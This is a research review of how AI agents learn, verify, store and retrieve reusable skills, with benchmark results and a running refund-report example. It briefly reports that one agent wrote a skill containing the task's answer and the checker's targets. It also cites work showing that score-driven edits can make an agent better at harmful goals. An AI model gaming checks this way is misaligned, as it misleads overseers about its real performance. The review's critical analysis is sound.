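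Functions helped more on longer jobs. The researchers wrote tasks that repeat similar work, such as adding five products to a cart or producing several sales, refund and tax reports, and scored each task by the share of its checkpoints the agent reached. On the admin site, the score rose from 58% without stored entries to 91% with ASI, while the average number of steps fell from 20.8 to 14.2. On the map site, the score rose from 40% to 100% and steps fell from 15.2 to 6.2. In one task, which required changing a billing address and a shipping address, the agent used up its 50 steps without finishing when it had no stored entries. It took 27 steps with text workflows and four with functions. Functions suit these tasks because the agent can call the same function several times in one run.

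ASI calls for functions of two to five steps. For the refund report, it would probably write one function to filter the orders and another to read a single page, which the agent would call repeatedly until it had read every page.

### Practising before the first task

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has an agent practise on a website before any user gives it a task. A model looks at the site and proposes something useful to learn, such as using Drugs.com to identify a pill from its markings. The agent attempts it, and a judge model decides whether it succeeded. Another model turns successful attempts into Python functions, and the system tests these with made-up inputs and repairs the ones that fail. The pill function takes the pill's imprint, colour and shape as parameters. Its documentation includes a log of past use, which records that several buttons matched "Search"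 and that the code now uses a more specific way to find the right one.

The functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, GPT-4o's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, although its rate on a car site didn't change. The main results don't include step counts, so they don't show whether the agent works faster.

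Practice also takes work. The agent spent 160 iterations on each website, either attempting a new skill or testing an old one in each iteration. For WebArena's five sites, that comes to 800 iterations, almost as many as the benchmark's 812 tasks. The practice would be more worthwhile for a company whose staff use the same site every day than for someone with a single question.

Agents also overlooked or misused the functions. One agent, asked to save a hamburger recipe, overlooked a function that would have found hamburger recipes. Another, asked for chocolate chip cookies without nuts, chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing. *Beyond Domains* (2026) treats finding an existing function and fitting it to the page as the main difficulty, ahead of writing a new one.

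### Finding the pattern that several runs share

ASI writes functions from one run at a time. A single run shows what the agent did, but not what it would have done if the page had looked different. *Lifting Traces to Logic* criticizes earlier methods for producing "state-blind" scripts, which lack the conditions needed to handle changes in the environment.

Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-DISCO*, compare many successful runs to find those conditions. They describe a task environment as a finite-state machine,

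M = (S, A, δ, S₀, S_goal).

S is the set of possible states, such as the pages of a website, and A is the set of actions. The function δ gives the next state for each state and action. S₀ contains the possible starting states, and S_goal contains the states in which the task is complete. These form a graph with states as points and actions as arrows between them, and a successful run is a path from a starting state to a goal state.

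Two runs can have different steps and still follow the same pattern. In one household run, an agent looks in two drawers, on a desk and on a bed before it finds a book. In another, it looks on two shelves and in two drawers before it finds a mug. Replacing the object and places with parameters turns both runs into the same loop: go to the next place, open it if it is closed, look for the object and stop on finding it. Similarly, if March's refunds filled three pages and April's filled five, comparing the two runs would show that reading a page belongs in a loop.

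An agent never sees the whole graph, so SKILL-DISCO uses language models to approximate the comparison. They rewrite each run as a program, split it into sub-tasks of at least two actions and group the sub-tasks that share a pattern. Each pattern K_k gets a reusability score,

r_k ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[K_k ≼ G_i],

which is the share of the N successful runs whose graph G_i contains the pattern. For patterns with high scores, a model writes a specification and then a function. The system tests the function on tasks it had set aside, and discards it if repeated repairs fail.

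Guo and colleagues tested the functions with two kinds of agent, both using GPT-4o. In each turn, or single decision by the model, ReAct reasons in words and takes one action, while CodeAct writes a short program that can carry out several. The table shows each agent's results without and then with the functions, on tasks not used to write them.

| Benchmark and agent | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Input tokens per task | Cost per task |
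|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 82.0% → 92.4% | 19.3 → 8.8 | 35,600 → 22,100 | 4.5¢ → 3.6¢ |
| ALFWorld, CodeAct | 96.3% → 99.3% | 3.6 → 3.2 | 7,721 → 8,468 | 1.09¢ → 1.07¢ |
| WebArena, ReAct | 23.9% → 29.1% | 5.9 → 5.1 | 50,914 → 51,068 | 11.5¢ → 12.2¢ |
| WebArena, CodeAct | 20.0% → 22.9% | 10.9 → 8.5 | 75,962 → 85,649 | 14.4¢ → 16.1¢ |

The ALFWorld library had five functions. When the researchers wrote functions from each run separately, without comparing runs, they got 43, many near-duplicates. With this larger library, CodeAct's success rate fell to 53.0%, below the 96.3% it achieved with no library, and its cost rose to 5.8 cents per task.

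### Fewer steps, but not always lower costs

All these step counts can overstate the work saved, because they count a call to a skill as one step, however many browser actions it carries out. *SkillAny* (2026), which presents another system for learning web skills, states this rule explicitly. Putting 14 clicks into a function cuts the count by 13, even if the run takes just as long and costs just as much.

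In SKILL-DISCO's WebArena tests, the ReAct agent with functions took 5.1 turns per task. About one of these turns was a function call, which carried out 2.8 actions on average. This works out to roughly seven browser actions per task, compared with 5.9 for the agent without functions, so the functions reduced the number of decisions the model made but not the number of browser actions.

Fewer turns didn't reliably lower costs either. For CodeAct on WebArena, turns fell by 22% while the cost per task rose by 12%. For ReAct, turns fell by 13% and the published cost rose by 5.5%. The 5.5% figure may be a mistake, because at the prices that reproduce the other rows, the token counts imply a cost of about 11.4 cents, a saving of only 1%.

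The design of the functions probably explains part of this. Their names and descriptions take up space in the prompt at every turn. SKILL-DISCO's functions also return a record of every action and the resulting page, so the model still has to read the pages the function went through. The refund function returns only the total and the number of orders, which avoids that reading but would give the agent less information if something went wrong.

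The agents with functions also solved more tasks, so a cost comparison should account for success rate. On WebArena, the cost per solved task (cost per task divided by success rate) fell from about 48 cents to 42 for ReAct, and from 72 to 70 for CodeAct.

The savings were clearer on ALFWorld, where tasks closely resemble each other. ReAct's cost fell by 20%. Guo and colleagues gave the functions to five other models running as CodeAct agents, whose costs fell by 16% to 41%. One of these, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, went from solving 54.5% of the tasks to 98.5%. But CodeAct with GPT-4o and no library was already cheaper and more successful than ReAct with a library. So before building a library, a developer whose agent takes one action at a time should try letting it write code during the run.

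In a direct comparison, skills cost less to use as code than as text. CodeAct solved 99.3% of ALFWorld tasks at 1.07 cents each when it had the skills as callable functions, and 97.0% at 1.42 cents each when it had the same skills as written descriptions. The written descriptions cost 30% more than using no skills, because the agent had to keep their full text in its prompt.

*SkillCraft* (2026) reports much larger savings. On its hard tasks, reusing skills cut token use by 77–78% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Its tasks require the agent to repeat the same combinations of tool calls, so these figures apply to highly repetitive work and may not hold for ordinary work.

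These figures also leave out the cost of writing the functions. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, includes it by calculating the average cost of each use as

C/N + c,

where C is the cost of writing the skill, N is the number of times it is used and c is the cost of running it once. Suppose an ordinary refund run costs $1, writing and testing the function costs $2, and a run with the function costs 20 cents. The function then pays for itself on its third use, and over a year of monthly reports the average is about 37 cents. C should also include the functions that fail their tests, which for ASI were the large majority.

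The robot study also tested whether its skills needed a language model to call them. Three finished skills, for tasks such as stacking bowls, succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts when ordinary code called them, and in 147 when a language model read the skill's description and made the calls. Likewise, a scheduled script could call `refund_total` on the first of each month without an agent. The agent is useful when someone asks for the figure in an unexpected way or the function stops with an error.

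There is less evidence on running times, which the results tables for ASI and SKILL-DISCO don't include. Fewer model calls should make a run faster, but a function that loads 20 pages still has to wait for all of them.

### Whether agents use the functions again

A function saves work only if a later task needs it. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two mathematics systems with reported accuracy gains over earlier methods.

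LEGO-Prover writes proofs that a computer can check and stores lemmas, small proven results that could help with other proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. The researchers found that 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts that led to successful proofs, but only one appeared word for word in two solutions. Searching for the lemmas' names alone, which allows for small edits, found only six cases of reuse.

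TroVE writes Python functions to answer maths questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 test questions, and it ended with 15 functions in its libraries. Reuse led to a correct answer in three cases, all involving two functions that test whether a number is prime or a perfect square.

When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also switched off sharing between problems, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem on a set of 12. TroVE scored higher without its library in three of the four subjects tested, with the same number of attempts per question. The researchers conclude that the systems improved mainly by correcting their own mistakes and by choosing the most common answer from several attempts.

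Their follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), tested LEGO-Prover with newer models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and again found no lemma reused word for word. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With equal budgets, the simpler method did as well or better.

This is strong evidence against judging a library by accuracy alone, but weaker evidence against callable skills in general. The researchers point out that the maths questions may be too varied for reuse, and Python's standard libraries already cover much of what the questions have in common. A monthly refund report has far more to reuse. But the same doubt applies to the web studies, because ASI's higher success rate doesn't show how often its functions helped in later tasks, and Wang, Gandhi and colleagues don't report a total.

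Some later studies do count reuse, in different ways:

- *SkillAny* measures the share of an agent's steps that call a retrieved skill. With GPT-4.1, this ranged from 31% on WebArena's GitLab site to 56% on its shopping site, including failed tasks and early tasks when the library was empty.
- *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) divides a series of tasks into 50 groups and counts the pairs in which a later group retrieves a skill from an earlier one. Skills for sub-tasks came up again more often than skills for whole tasks on all three benchmarks. But an agent can retrieve a skill without using it.
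- *ReSkill* (2026) compares the code of robot programs. Of 611 functions written for ten tasks, 19% were identical to a function in another task. For four tasks added later, the figure was 39% of 345 functions.

These results show much more reuse than those of the maths systems, at least where tasks share parts. But a function can be called often and still save little, as SKILL-DISCO's costs on WebArena show. For the refund report, the owner would need to record each call to `refund_total`, whether the total was right, and what the whole run cost.

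## Checking an entry before it is kept

A procedure can read well and still make an agent perform worse. The main evidence comes from benchmarks that run the same tasks with and without a stored skill.

### Skills that models write unaided

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 tasks with automatic checkers, over 7,308 runs. Agents worked with no skills, with curated skills that people had written or chosen and then reviewed, or with skills they wrote themselves just before starting. Curated skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. Self-written skills lowered the rate by 1.3 points on the five combinations of model and harness that allowed them. Even curated skills lowered the success rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, in one case by 39 points.

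The model wrote these skills from what it already knew, before any agent had attempted the task. Many were vague, such as advice to use a certain data library without saying how. The result applies only partly to distilling, because a trace of a successful run contains facts that no model could have known beforehand, such as which menu in the shop's admin site lists refunds.

A later version of the benchmark, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), tests 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Curated skills raised the success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, almost the same gain as in the earlier version. These skills were unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for publicly available skills.

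The later version also changed how agents wrote their own skills. One agent read the task and inspected its files, then wrote skills without solving the task. A fresh agent then attempted it with those skills. On the three combinations tested, the success rate was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Bad advice explains only part of this drop, because in 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined closely, the second agent never opened the skills. In another case, writing the skill took up the whole run, so the agent produced no answer.

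But some of the advice was wrong. One task asked for the mass of an object in a 3D scan. The generated skill gave the file's units as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agent ran the script without questioning it, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to also accept the millimetre reading, so the task was not as clear as it should have been. Still, the curated skill had included a warning against this assumption.

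Generated skills did better in a benchmark by Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), *SkillLearnBench*. They tried four ways of writing a skill from a task's instructions and one example:

- writing it in a single pass
- attempting the task, reviewing the attempt and revising the skill
- asking questions of a teacher who had access to the human-written skill
- following Anthropic's skill-creator.

Each skill then had to work on several versions of its task with different data. The agent solved 10.2% of these with no skill and 74.5% with human-written skills. With skills written by one of the six models tested, it solved 30.3%, 26.5%, 34.0% and 16.7% under the four methods, in the order above. Across all six models, the best method closed about 45% of the gap between no skill and human-written skills.

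The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Most of these tasks came from SkillsBench, and Zhong and colleagues kept only versions that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill. Mediocre advice can't lower the success rate much when an agent already fails that often.

The second method is the closest to distilling, because the agent learns from its own attempt, but it did worse here than writing the skill in a single pass. Zhong and colleagues found that more rounds of revision helped when the feedback came from outside, while agents that relied on their own feedback drifted.

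### What a model removes when it rewrites a skill

Models can also spoil a good skill. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them. Each model did this thirty times in a row, working from its previous version, with no task to try the skill on and no score. Thirty untested rewrites is an extreme case, but some products do make untested edits. The paper cites Hermes Agent, which does so by default.

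Each model then used its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, average success fell by 14.6 points, including 7.1 from the first rewrite. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models achieved with no skill.

To find out what had gone missing, Guo, Chen and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. The models mostly kept what they would have written anyway, since 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none.

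The researchers then put lost items back. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Expert's original | After 30 rewrites | Items in none of the ten restored | Other lost items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 30.1 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

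On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model never wrote by itself recovered twice as much as restoring the others. Restoring all the items added little more, so the recovery doesn't depend only on how much text was restored.

The invented refund procedure includes the line "Payments and Customers do not list refunded orders." A model could not guess this about the shop, and might well cut the line as clutter when asked to tidy the procedure. Before accepting a rewrite, the shop owner can compare it with the old version and ask for a reason for every deletion.

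Guo, Chen and colleagues also propose SkillDiff, which keeps the skill's wording unchanged. It adds a bold tag to each item that appears in none of the model's ten skills, and a note with the instruction to copy those items into the plan word for word. This raised success on SkillsBench by 4.8 points on average. Individual models gained between 1.1 and 12.6 points, or one to eleven more of the 87 tasks, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

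### Running the code

The easiest way to check a callable skill is to run it. This exposes crashes, missing parameters, and buttons the code can't find. Agent Skill Induction's re-run test also requires the original task to succeed again.

A script can run without errors and still give a wrong answer. Li, Liu and colleagues describe a generated script for reading a person's vital signs from radar data. Its limits for rejecting implausible values were so loose that its own implausible result passed. The curated skill included a second calculation as a cross-check.

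Comparing the output with a known answer catches more of these errors, provided the test case can reveal them. Suppose `refund_total` adds up the full price of each refunded order when it should add the amount refunded. If every refund in March was a full refund, the total will match the accountant's figure. A month with one partial refund would expose the mistake. The owner should therefore test the function on months that differ from the one it came from.

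Another weakness of repeating the original task is that the entry may contain the answer. For a SkillsBench task about a web app's visual stability, an agent wrote a skill that named the app's faulty components and listed the page elements the checker would inspect. Claude Code solved the task every time with this skill and never with the curated skill, which gave general guidance. The generated skill would pass any test that reused the same app but would help little with a different one.

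At the hypothetical price of 20 cents a run, testing the refund function on six past months would cost $1.20. Testing the written procedure would cost more, since each run takes more model calls.

### Requiring a better score on other tasks

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) requires every change to a skill to pass this kind of test. It divides the available tasks into three groups. The agent learns from the training tasks, results on the selection tasks determine whether a change is kept, and the test tasks measure the final result.

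The agent first runs a batch of training tasks with the current skill. A second model reads the successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It ranks these and applies only the best few, by default at most four, so that a single update can't rewrite the whole document. The agent then runs the selection tasks with the new version. If s is the current skill, s′ is the new one and r(s, xᵢ) is the score on selection task xᵢ, the system keeps s′ only when

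(1/n) Σ r(s′, xᵢ) > (1/n) Σ r(s, xᵢ).

A tie counts as a failure. The system records rejected edits so that the second model can avoid proposing them again.

With GPT-5.5, SkillOpt raised the average score on six benchmarks from 58.8% with no skill to 82.3%. On spreadsheet tasks, the score rose from 41.8% to 80.7%, compared with 72.9% for a human-written skill. These are the developers' own results, but a rival team testing EVISKILL, its own method for improving skills, also found that SkillOpt beat having no skill in all twelve published combinations of four models and three benchmarks.

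It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the acceptance rule, because the component tests by Yang, Gong and colleagues remove other parts of the system, such as the record of rejected edits, but leave the rule in place. Between one and four updates passed the rule on each benchmark, which they take as evidence that it has a real effect. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) drops the record of rejected edits and much of the rest of the system, keeps the test on separate tasks, and reports better results than the full system on all six benchmarks. A builder could reasonably start with the simpler version.

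Training one skill took between 20.8 million and 213.8 million tokens, which is a lot for an occasional job. ALFWorld, the household benchmark, had 39 training tasks and 140 selection tasks, and each new version of the skill was tested on the selection tasks. The shop owner, who needs one refund report a month, would never save enough tokens to make up for the training.

SkillOpt also needs automatic scoring, which the owner has only for months that the accountant has already totalled.

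An entry that passes the tasks used to select it may still fail on later ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested several methods on simulated market trading. At each update, they used an acceptance rule to choose among proposed skills, then tested all the proposals on situations the rule had not used. Stricter rules cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but also passed over a better proposal 16.5% of the time. The rule's tests agreed with the later results only about 56% of the time, whether or not the rule was stricter. The stricter rules helped mainly by accepting fewer changes.

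In the same study, SkillOpt did better than a non-learning agent in situations that resembled the training ones, but slightly worse when conditions changed. Trading is a hard case because prices are noisy and each agent learned from only five episodes. A refund total should be easier to test. Even so, the selection tasks need to include the kinds of variation the agent will meet later.

A score also measures only part of what matters. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests a plugin version of SkillOpt on tasks that include harmful goals. When the score rewards completing a harmful goal, an edit that makes the agent better at causing harm can pass and become permanent. In a more ordinary case, a test that checks only the refund total would not detect that a procedure also exports every customer's address.

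SkillOpt compares each version of a skill with the one before it, so a bad starting skill could improve and still be worse than using no skill. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by running the same tasks with and without a proposed skill before approving it. Each proposal must also state where the skill applies and what result would show the proposal to be wrong. The test records steps and invalid actions as well as success, which would reveal a skill that succeeds but takes more steps.

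All these tests can still overstate how much an entry will help in daily use. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that the evidence for skills comes almost entirely from agents with no memory of earlier work, doing tasks where someone had already picked the right skill.

### Replaying part of an old run

*EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the survey's Zhou and Wang) tests an edit by replaying only the part of a run that prompted it. When an edit is meant to fix one mistake, this is a more direct way to check whether it does than testing it on whole tasks.

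One system keeps a card for each proposed edit to a skill, which records the edit and the steps in past traces that support it. To test an edit based on steps s to t, the system restores the environment to its state just before step s by repeating the earlier recorded actions. The agent then continues with the edited skill. A model compares the new steps with the old ones and accepts the edit, rejects it, or sends it back for revision and another replay.

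In February's refund report, the agent went wrong after filtering the order list, when it added up only the first page. The replay would start from the filtered list and show whether the agent now goes on to the second page. The model wouldn't have to work out again how to reach that list.

Many edits that seem sensible fail this test. The share that failed their first replay was 20.7% on ALFWorld, 41.8% on AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and web apps, and 42.5% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Revision often fixed the edits that the model sent back, including 49 of 54 on ScienceWorld.

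An edit can fix its own part of the task but cause problems elsewhere. Edits that pass the replay therefore go into a combined revision, which must also beat the current skill on separate validation tasks. If the revision fails, the system replays each edit alone and provisionally keeps those that still work. About 73% of the 96 edits kept this way later became part of an accepted skill, and these would have been lost if the system had permanently rejected the whole revision.

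Without the replay step, average success with three GPT models fell by 2.5 points on ALFWorld, 4.6 on AppWorld and 2.9 on ScienceWorld. The full system had the best score in 14 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over SkillOpt was sometimes small. With GPT-5.5 on ALFWorld, for instance, it scored 96.3% to SkillOpt's 94.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 134.

The same experiments show the risk of skipping such checks. With GPT-5.5 on ScienceWorld, agents solved 76.3% of tasks with no skill, but only 65.4% with a skill from Trace2Skill, which doesn't require a skill to improve the score on separate tasks before keeping it. Agents solved 80.1% with a skill from SkillOpt and 83.4% with one from EVISKILL. The methods differ in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

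Replaying part of a run uses fewer model decisions than repeating all of it, but each edit needs at least one replay and one judgement, in addition to the validation tasks. The judge is also a model and can be wrong. Above all, the environment has to allow a return to an earlier state. A simulated kitchen allows this, but a live shop may have received new orders since February, and an agent can't safely replay a step that sent money to a customer. The shop's owner would therefore need a test copy of the site.

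### Asking a person

A reviewer can notice problems that no score covers, such as an answer copied into the instructions, a wrong assumption about units or a step that exposes private data. The reviewers for SkillsBench checked each skill for errors and for solutions to the specific task. They spent at least 30 minutes on every submission that passed the automatic checks, and also ran agents with and without the skills. Of 400 submissions, 87 were included in the later version of SkillsBench.

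That half hour covered the task, its data and its checker as well as the skill. Reading a finished skill takes less time. SkillOpt's ran from 379 to 1,995 tokens, a few pages at most. But an agent that writes a new entry after every run would soon produce more than one person could read. It makes sense to save human review for entries the agent will use often, or that can move money or delete something.

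Reviewers are less able to predict whether an agent needs the advice. In the later version of SkillsBench, agents did worse with the curated skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, equal to four of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance may account for some of these cases. But Li, Liu and colleagues found recurring problems when they compared the traces. Some skills led agents to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. Others replaced an approach that already worked, or required a tool that the agent couldn't debug. A specialist could read such a skill and find no errors, so detecting the harm would require comparing runs with and without it.

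The shop owner may know something about the refund procedure that is missing from both a model and a set of past months. Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards in June, and the site lists their refunds on a separate page. The procedure would pass the test on every earlier month, but the owner, reading "Open Orders", would know that it needs another step.

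## Storing entries and finding the right one later

The agent can easily store the refund procedure in a folder on disk or a row in a database. Finding it a month later is harder, because when the shop owner asks for the next total, the agent has to search a library of entries for it.

### How the losses multiply

A return is a task of a kind that the agent has already worked on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library has an entry for 90% of returns, and that the agent gets to see it in 60% of those cases. The entry fits the task in 80% of the cases that remain, and the agent follows it in 90% of those. Each percentage applies only to the cases left over from the one before, so they multiply:

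0.90 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.39.

The library helps about 39% of the time when a task returns. Writing the missing entries would raise this only to 43%, while finding entries 90% of the time instead of 60% would raise it to 58%. A builder may therefore gain more from improving search than from adding entries. Real retrieval rates can also be low. In one test on recurring tasks, a harness showed the agent the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns.

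### Searching by similarity

One way to find an entry is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness computes one for each entry in advance. When a request comes in, it computes an embedding for that too and picks the closest entries, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖).

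Here q is the request's embedding and e is the entry's. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the request's embedding is (3, 4), an entry about refunds at (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, while an entry about stock levels at (4, −3) scores 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more.

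This kind of search is fast and takes little compute, even in a very large library. But it measures whether an entry is about the same subject, not whether it will help. For example, "Total last month's refunds" and "refund this customer" are close in meaning but need different procedures.

Some systems also consider past results when choosing an entry. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (Xu and Wang, 2026) describes MemCryst, which multiplies each skill's similarity score by a rating of its recent success. After each task, the rating moves a fifth of the way towards 1 if the agent succeeded or towards 0 if it failed, so a rating of 0.5 would become 0.6 or 0.4. Every skill in the prompt gets the same credit, so a useless skill's rating can rise because it appeared alongside a good one.

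MemCryst does something similar for stored facts. It solved 63.2% of 600 household tasks with both adjustments on and 59.7% with both off. But when Xu and Wang ran the full system on the same tasks in four other orders, its score ranged from 57.5% to 63.8%, so the gain could be due to chance.

### A list the agent reads for itself

*The Router Within* (2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex put a list of skill names and descriptions in the agent's prompt and let the agent choose which skills to open. The builder doesn't have to set up a search, and the agent can open another skill partway through a run if the task needs it.

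In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how well agents find the skills they need as the list of installed skills grows. They ran three open models on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, always installing the skills each task needed and adding up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. With no additions, agents opened 73.6% of the skills they needed. With 1,000 additions, they opened 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. Agents rarely opened a wrong skill instead.

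When the models saw the same long list and only had to choose from it, they still picked 73.9% of the needed skills. Their difficulty came from choosing skills while also doing the task.

In a smaller test on ten tasks, agents with 1,000 extra skills opened 18.6% of the skills they needed. Replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length raised this to 63.9%, so the length of the list explains little of the drop. Telling agents to consider skills before starting raised it only to 44.6%.

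The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, a much smaller drop than in skills opened. For Claude Opus 4.6, tested on 37 tasks, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, while the share of needed skills the model opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9%. A builder who tracked only the success rate would hardly notice that the agent was opening far fewer of the skills it needed.

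Better descriptions may help agents find the right skill. *Skill++* (2026) rewrites the name and description of each new skill to separate it from similar ones already in the library, and lists related tasks the skill doesn't cover. The refund procedure excludes refunds by product, but the agent sees this only after opening SKILL.md, because the exclusion is in the body of the file. Adding it to the description would let the agent see it sooner.

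### Handing the choice to a router

A router picks a few entries before the run starts, so the agent sees only those. Liu and colleagues compared three simple routers, each choosing up to five skills. The table shows the routers' results with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed.

| Method | Needed skills selected | Tasks solved in three attempts | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No router, full list in the prompt | – | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
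| A language model picks from the list | 73.9% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| Embedding search | 74.1% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
| Embedding search, then a model picks | 81.9% | 52.8% | 554,000 |

All three routers cut token use by more than 70%, mainly because the agent no longer kept the long list in its context at every step. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, using the full list became impractical, but the agent still solved 50.4% of tasks when a model chose from search results, compared with 41.5% with search alone. In the combined method, a model first writes several search queries, so it is less likely to miss part of a multi-part job.

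Routers also have drawbacks. At 1,000 skills, the combined method typically took 41 seconds before the agent could start. The agent also can't see a skill it needs later if the router left it out. Liu and colleagues consider the plain list usable for small, curated libraries. They recommend having a model choose from the list at around a hundred skills, and search followed by a model's choice for thousands.

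A router can also read more of each skill than the agent does. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using about 80,000 skills and 75 requests. When routers had only names and descriptions instead of the full text, they ranked a needed skill first less often, by 37 to 44 percentage points. The best untrained router dropped from 68.0% of requests to 24.0%.

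An entry's full text contains details that its description leaves out. In the refund procedure, for example, only the full text mentions that the sales report omits refunds. A search of the full text could find this procedure in response to a question about why the sales report looks wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also had a model write new descriptions of the needed skills from each skill's full text. This raised the routers' scores to between 52.7% and 61.3%, still 7 to 21 points below their scores with the full text. The comparison favoured the new descriptions because the competing skills kept their old ones. But the library was deliberately crowded with similar skills, so reading the full text should matter less for a business with 20 distinct procedures.

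For very large libraries with many similar skills, Zheng and colleagues trained their own router. A small model uses embeddings to find 20 candidates, and another compares each one's text with the request. The router ranked a needed skill first for 74.0% of requests and ran 5.8 times as fast as the best untrained router, which is 13 times larger. Training may not be necessary, though, since *SkillsVote* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working from a prompt, matched this router's first choices on the full library of 79,141 skills. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did worse once the library reached 50,000 skills.

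*The Router Within* proposes having the agent's own model choose which skill to use. The system scans the skill library using the model's internal state, and the model then examines the best candidates in full. No skill text enters the agent's prompt until the model has chosen a skill. This method requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a model through an API usually don't have.

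### Relevant entries and random ones

Finding the right entries is worth the effort only if it matters which ones the agent sees. Xu and Wang tested this with one library that MemCryst had learned. They froze the library and had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, use it on 100 new household tasks from ALFWorld. The library held facts, skills (written procedures) and episodes (short records of past tasks, each with a diagnosis and a lesson). The researchers gave the agent relevant facts and skills, random facts and skills of about the same total length, or the relevant facts with episodes in place of skills.

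| Entries shown | Tasks solved | Tokens of entries | Total input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts and skills | 75% | 365 | 25,900 |
| Random facts and skills | 58% | 369 | 35,200 |
| Relevant facts and episodes | 72% | 963 | 36,600 |

Relevant entries worked better than random ones (p = 0.0033). They also cut total input by about a quarter. The relevant and random entries were equally long, so the saving must have come from the rest of the run, probably because the agent needed fewer steps.

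The difference between skills and episodes is less certain. The agent solved 12 tasks only with skills and nine only with episodes, which could easily be chance (p = 0.664), but skills used 29% less input. None of these figures include the work of building the library. The test also never ran the agent without entries, so it doesn't show whether random entries are worse than none.

### Hiding entries that do harm

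An entry on the right subject can still hurt performance. *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule to check that each name matches one contact before requesting a payment. The rule helped with shared expenses, where names were ambiguous, but hurt on tasks that involved only one app. Its average effect was close to zero, so a test that measured only averages would miss both effects.

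Their system, Assay, estimates these effects by experiment. It runs 15 development tasks 12 times each, and in each round includes every skill with a probability of 40%. The effect of skill j on task i is

C(j, i) = success rate with j − success rate without j.

For a new task, Assay finds the eight most similar development tasks and averages each skill's effects on them, giving more weight to closer matches. It then hides skills with a negative predicted effect, usually five or six out of about 100. If this would leave too few skills, it shows the whole library.

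On 417 hard tasks from AppWorld, GPT-5.1 solved 52.5% with no skills, 49.9% with an unfiltered library and 66.4% with Assay. Some of the gain came from five human-written templates that Assay adds, rather than from hiding skills. In a breakdown on 168 easier tasks, the templates accounted for about 6 points, cleaning up the library in advance for 2.0 and hiding skills task by task for 7.5. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing.

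Wang and colleagues also conclude that over 90% of the 103 skills in GPT-5.1's library helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The evidence for this is weak because each effect comes from about five runs with the skill and seven without, so even a skill that did nothing could appear to help on one task and hurt on another. A reversed test gives better support for the method. Success fell by 4.7 points when the system hid the skills with the best scores instead of the worst.

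The measurements take 180 runs for each model. At the invented price of $1 a run, they would cost $180 per model, far more than a monthly refund report could save.

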